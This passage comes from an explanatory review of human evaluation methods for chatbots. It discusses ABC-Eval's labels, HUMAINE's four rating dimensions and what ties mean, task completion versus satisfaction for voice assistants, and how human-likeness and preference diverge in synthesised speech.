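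Some of these counts depend on the statistical tests and their sample sizes. A chatbot's 32 conversations contain about 480 of its replies, and the tests on behaviour labels appear to treat every reply as independent, even though confusion in one reply may carry over to later ones. This gives the labels an unfair advantage over conversation ratings, which provide only 32 scores. Comparisons had little chance of producing a significant result, because without ties a chatbot needed to win 23 of 32, or 72%. The contrast between labels and turn ratings is fairer, because both use every reply.

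A narrow label may also separate more pairs because it measures something different. Suppose one chatbot often contradicts itself and another often forgets what the user said. Both could fairly get the same general consistency score. The self-contradiction label would separate them, but it wouldn't show which is more consistent overall. Similarly, the researchers say the label for contradicting the user may have separated only one pair because these four chatbots happened to make that mistake about equally often.

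### Fifteen minutes or three

| Method | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|
| All 16 behaviour labels | 25.6 |
| Behaviour labels in the final version | 15.2 |
| Turn ratings | 19.9 |
| Conversation ratings | 2.8 |
| Comparisons | 4.4 |

The final version of ABC-Eval takes less time than turn ratings, but only because the researchers dropped some labels after seeing the results. Using all 16 labels took longer.

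The study compared the methods on equal numbers of conversations, although some methods take much longer than others. An annotator can rate about five whole conversations in the time it takes to add the final behaviour labels to one, and having five times as many scores would make smaller differences detectable. This advantage is smaller if the conversations have to be collected first. Students took about 8 minutes to hold each one, so collecting and scoring a new conversation takes about 11 minutes with ratings and 23 with behaviour labels. The researchers consider conversation ratings the most efficient way to measure overall quality, and they recommend adding behaviour labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

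That advice is based on one group of annotators and four chatbots chosen in 2021. About 5% of the chatbots' replies contradicted the chatbot itself, contradicted the user or repeated something, and 15% to 20% violated common sense. Antisocial replies were so rare that the label for them did not distinguish any pair of chatbots. Labels for contradiction could become equally uninformative for current assistants, at least in short conversations, unless researchers label many more replies or choose conversations likely to cause contradictions.

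### How HUMAINE reduced 30 measures to four dimensions

HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models by Petrova and colleagues, provides evidence from much newer systems. Its dimensions came from a pilot study in which 514 people in the United States each did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing a gift, using a different model for each task. They rated each conversation on 30 measures, including usefulness, tone, accuracy, flexibility and honesty.

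The researchers had expected five dimensions: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. When they fitted this model to the data, some estimated correlations between dimensions were above 1, including 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning.

These are estimates of how strongly the qualities behind the answers correlate, after allowing for random error in single answers. Like the correction for unreliable scores in the previous section, they can exceed 1. Suppose that measures of the same dimension correlate at 0.80 with one another, and measures of task effectiveness correlate at 0.805 with measures of reasoning. The estimate is then 0.805 ÷ 0.80, or 1.006. A participant's answer about usefulness would predict their answer about accuracy at least as well as it would predict their answer to another question about effectiveness. The data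 then do not support treating effectiveness and reasoning as two dimensions.

Models with three or five factors ran into a similar problem when the researchers let the data determine the groups. The factors appeared to explain more than 100% of the variation in some measures. A version with four factors was more stable, and the final dimensions were:

- core task performance and reasoning
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
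- communication style and presentation
- trust, ethics and safety

Petrova and colleagues support this list with Cronbach's alphas between 0.89 and 0.97. Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, is high when a person's answers to the questions in a group rise and fall together. It can't show that the groups are distinct, because if all 30 answers reflected one general impression, any eight of them would have a high alpha.

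The data didn't fully determine the list of dimensions either. The researchers report that adaptiveness merged with task effectiveness and reasoning in the pilot, but they kept it with fluidity in a separate dimension. They describe the four dimensions as a balance between the evidence and conceptual detail. Each person in the pilot also answered all 30 questions about the same conversation, which makes a halo effect likely. Raters who judged only one dimension might still distinguish it, even if it merged with others in the pilot.

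### Different rankings, one main impression

In the main study, the 23,404 participants chose their own topics and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three turns, they answered one question for each dimension and one about the overall winner, with ties allowed.

Models ranked differently on different dimensions. Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style and fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. The paper is inconsistent about which model came first for communication style, naming Gemini 2.5 Pro in one place and a DeepSeek model in another.

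Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable even on the overall question, and the trust ranking relies on the roughly one-third of answers that named a winner. But a company choosing a model to solve problems would have reason to look at a different column than one choosing a model for casual conversation.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later analysis of 51 models with data up to June 2026, reports that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variance in the five answers. Prolific calls this a halo effect. Differences in how severely people rate can't be the cause, because each person compared two models directly. But a model that really is better at everything would also produce a strong single factor, and one of the five questions asks for an overall verdict, which should correlate with the other four answers.

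The pattern of answers within each vote is more informative. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes that had an overall winner into three groups.

| Pattern | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| The winner was ahead on every dimension, with at most one tie | About 42% |
| The winner was ahead on some dimensions and tied on the others | About 41% |
| The loser was ahead on at least one dimension | About 17% |

In about one vote in six, the person said that the losing model was better in some way. Careless clicking would produce some of these votes, but it is unlikely to explain them all, because the patterns matched the topics of the conversations and the comments people wrote. Votes in which people trusted the losing model more were most common in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. In other votes, people chose the friendlier answer even though it had accomplished less.

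The dimensions also mattered for the overall ranking. The models at the top did not lead any of the four dimensions, though they avoided doing badly on any, and most models that led a dimension ranked lower overall. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, ranking fourth overall and first for fluidity. If raters had answered every question from a general impression alone, the overall leaders should usually have led the separate dimensions too.

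### What a tie means

In HUMAINE, ties made up 65% of answers about trust, ethics and safety but only 10% of those about the overall winner, so at least 55% of comparisons had an overall winner but a tie on trust. The most obvious explanation is that the models were equally trustworthy. Developers have worked hard on safety, and most models can probably discuss an everyday topic, such as a recipe, without raising ethical problems.

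The question may also have been unclear, because it covered reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety at once. A rater who found one model more accurate and the other more open about its limits might still have declared a tie.

People may also have had too little opportunity to see a difference. When a language model classified the conversations, it labelled 71.5% as requests for information, and common topics included sport and cooking. The median conversation had six turns. A false statement about a football match makes a model less reliable, but only a user who already knows the result or looks it up will notice. Petrova and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend testing trust in conversations about sensitive or high-stakes subjects.

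The later data give this view some support, since judgments of trust went against the overall choice more often in conversations about subjects such as health and law. People could apparently judge trust separately when the topic gave them a reason to. Still, this doesn't rule out the other explanations for ordinary conversations, where the models may really have been equal.

HUMAINE's method of pairing models is a less likely cause. It favoured pairs whose result was hard to predict, which should produce more ties, but it used the same pairs for every question. Raters' habits also affect how often they declare a tie. On task performance, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie 32% of the time, compared with 39% for those over 55. Prolific also found that a person's previous votes helped to predict whether they would declare a tie.

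Researchers could test these explanations by showing people two answers to a medical question, one of which contains dangerous advice. If most people still declared a tie, the problem would be the rating question or their lack of knowledge. If they chose the safe answer, ties in ordinary conversations would more likely mean that the models didn't differ or that the conversations didn't reveal a difference. Asking about reliability, ethics and safety separately would then show whether combining them in one question hides differences.

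The youngest group rated 32% of comparisons as ties on task performance, but fewer than 10% as ties overall. So in at least 22% of their comparisons, they chose an overall winner without seeing a difference in task performance, and something else, such as style, must have decided those votes.

### Correlated judgements, different choices

Two measures can correlate strongly across systems and still rank two of them in opposite orders. Gan and colleagues checked how many of the required steps voice assistants completed in conversations where they had to use tools, such as a calendar. Across the seven models, completion rates correlated at 0.87 with users' satisfaction. But GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% of the steps and scored 3.52 for satisfaction, while Qwen3-Omni completed 36.6% and scored 3.73. The gap in satisfaction could easily be chance, but completing far more steps brought GPT-4o-mini-audio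 no visible advantage in satisfaction.

A study of synthesised speech is a cleaner test, because different people answered each question. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, used 120 remarks that actors had improvised as customer-service agents. Six commercial systems synthesised the same words, each using eight voices. In each trial, listeners heard the customer's previous remark and then two versions of the agent's reply.

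The researchers randomly assigned 455 listeners to judge either which agent sounded more like a real person or which agent they would prefer to talk to. Because no listener answered both questions, one listener's general impression of an agent couldn't make the two sets of answers correlate. The table shows the estimated chance of winning against an average system for each of the four systems whose rank changed between the two questions.

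| System | Sounds more human | Preferred to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The changes for Rime, Deepgram and Google were statistically significant, but the change for ElevenLabs was not. The two judgements still had much in common. OpenAI's system came last on both. Cartesia's came first for preference and nearly tied for first on human-likeness. Listeners in both groups also tended to favour faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses.

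Girard and colleagues tested whether the results differed only because one question was easier and listeners answered it more consistently, and they rejected that explanation. If it were true, all the gaps between systems would have grown or shrunk by the same factor, and the order of the systems would have stayed the same.

In a second experiment, 199 other listeners compared the systems with the actors' own recordings. They judged the system more human in 19% of trials but preferred to talk to it in 36%. Cartesia's system matched the actors on preference, at 49%, although every system was well behind them on human-likeness. Years earlier, See and colleagues found a similar pattern with written chatbots, the best of which came much closer to people on engagingness than on humanness.

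The experiments covered only six systems. Differences between voices from the same system were about three-quarters as large as those between systems, so a company that tests only one voice from each could rank the systems differently. Because the words were always the same, the results apply only to delivery.

Even so, on these estimates, a company choosing between Deepgram and Google would pick Deepgram if it asked listeners which sounds more human, and Google if it asked which they would rather talk to. The choice of question would also affect how a developer adjusts a voice, because listeners preferred to talk to agents whose pitch varied more, but more variation didn't reliably make an agent sound more human.
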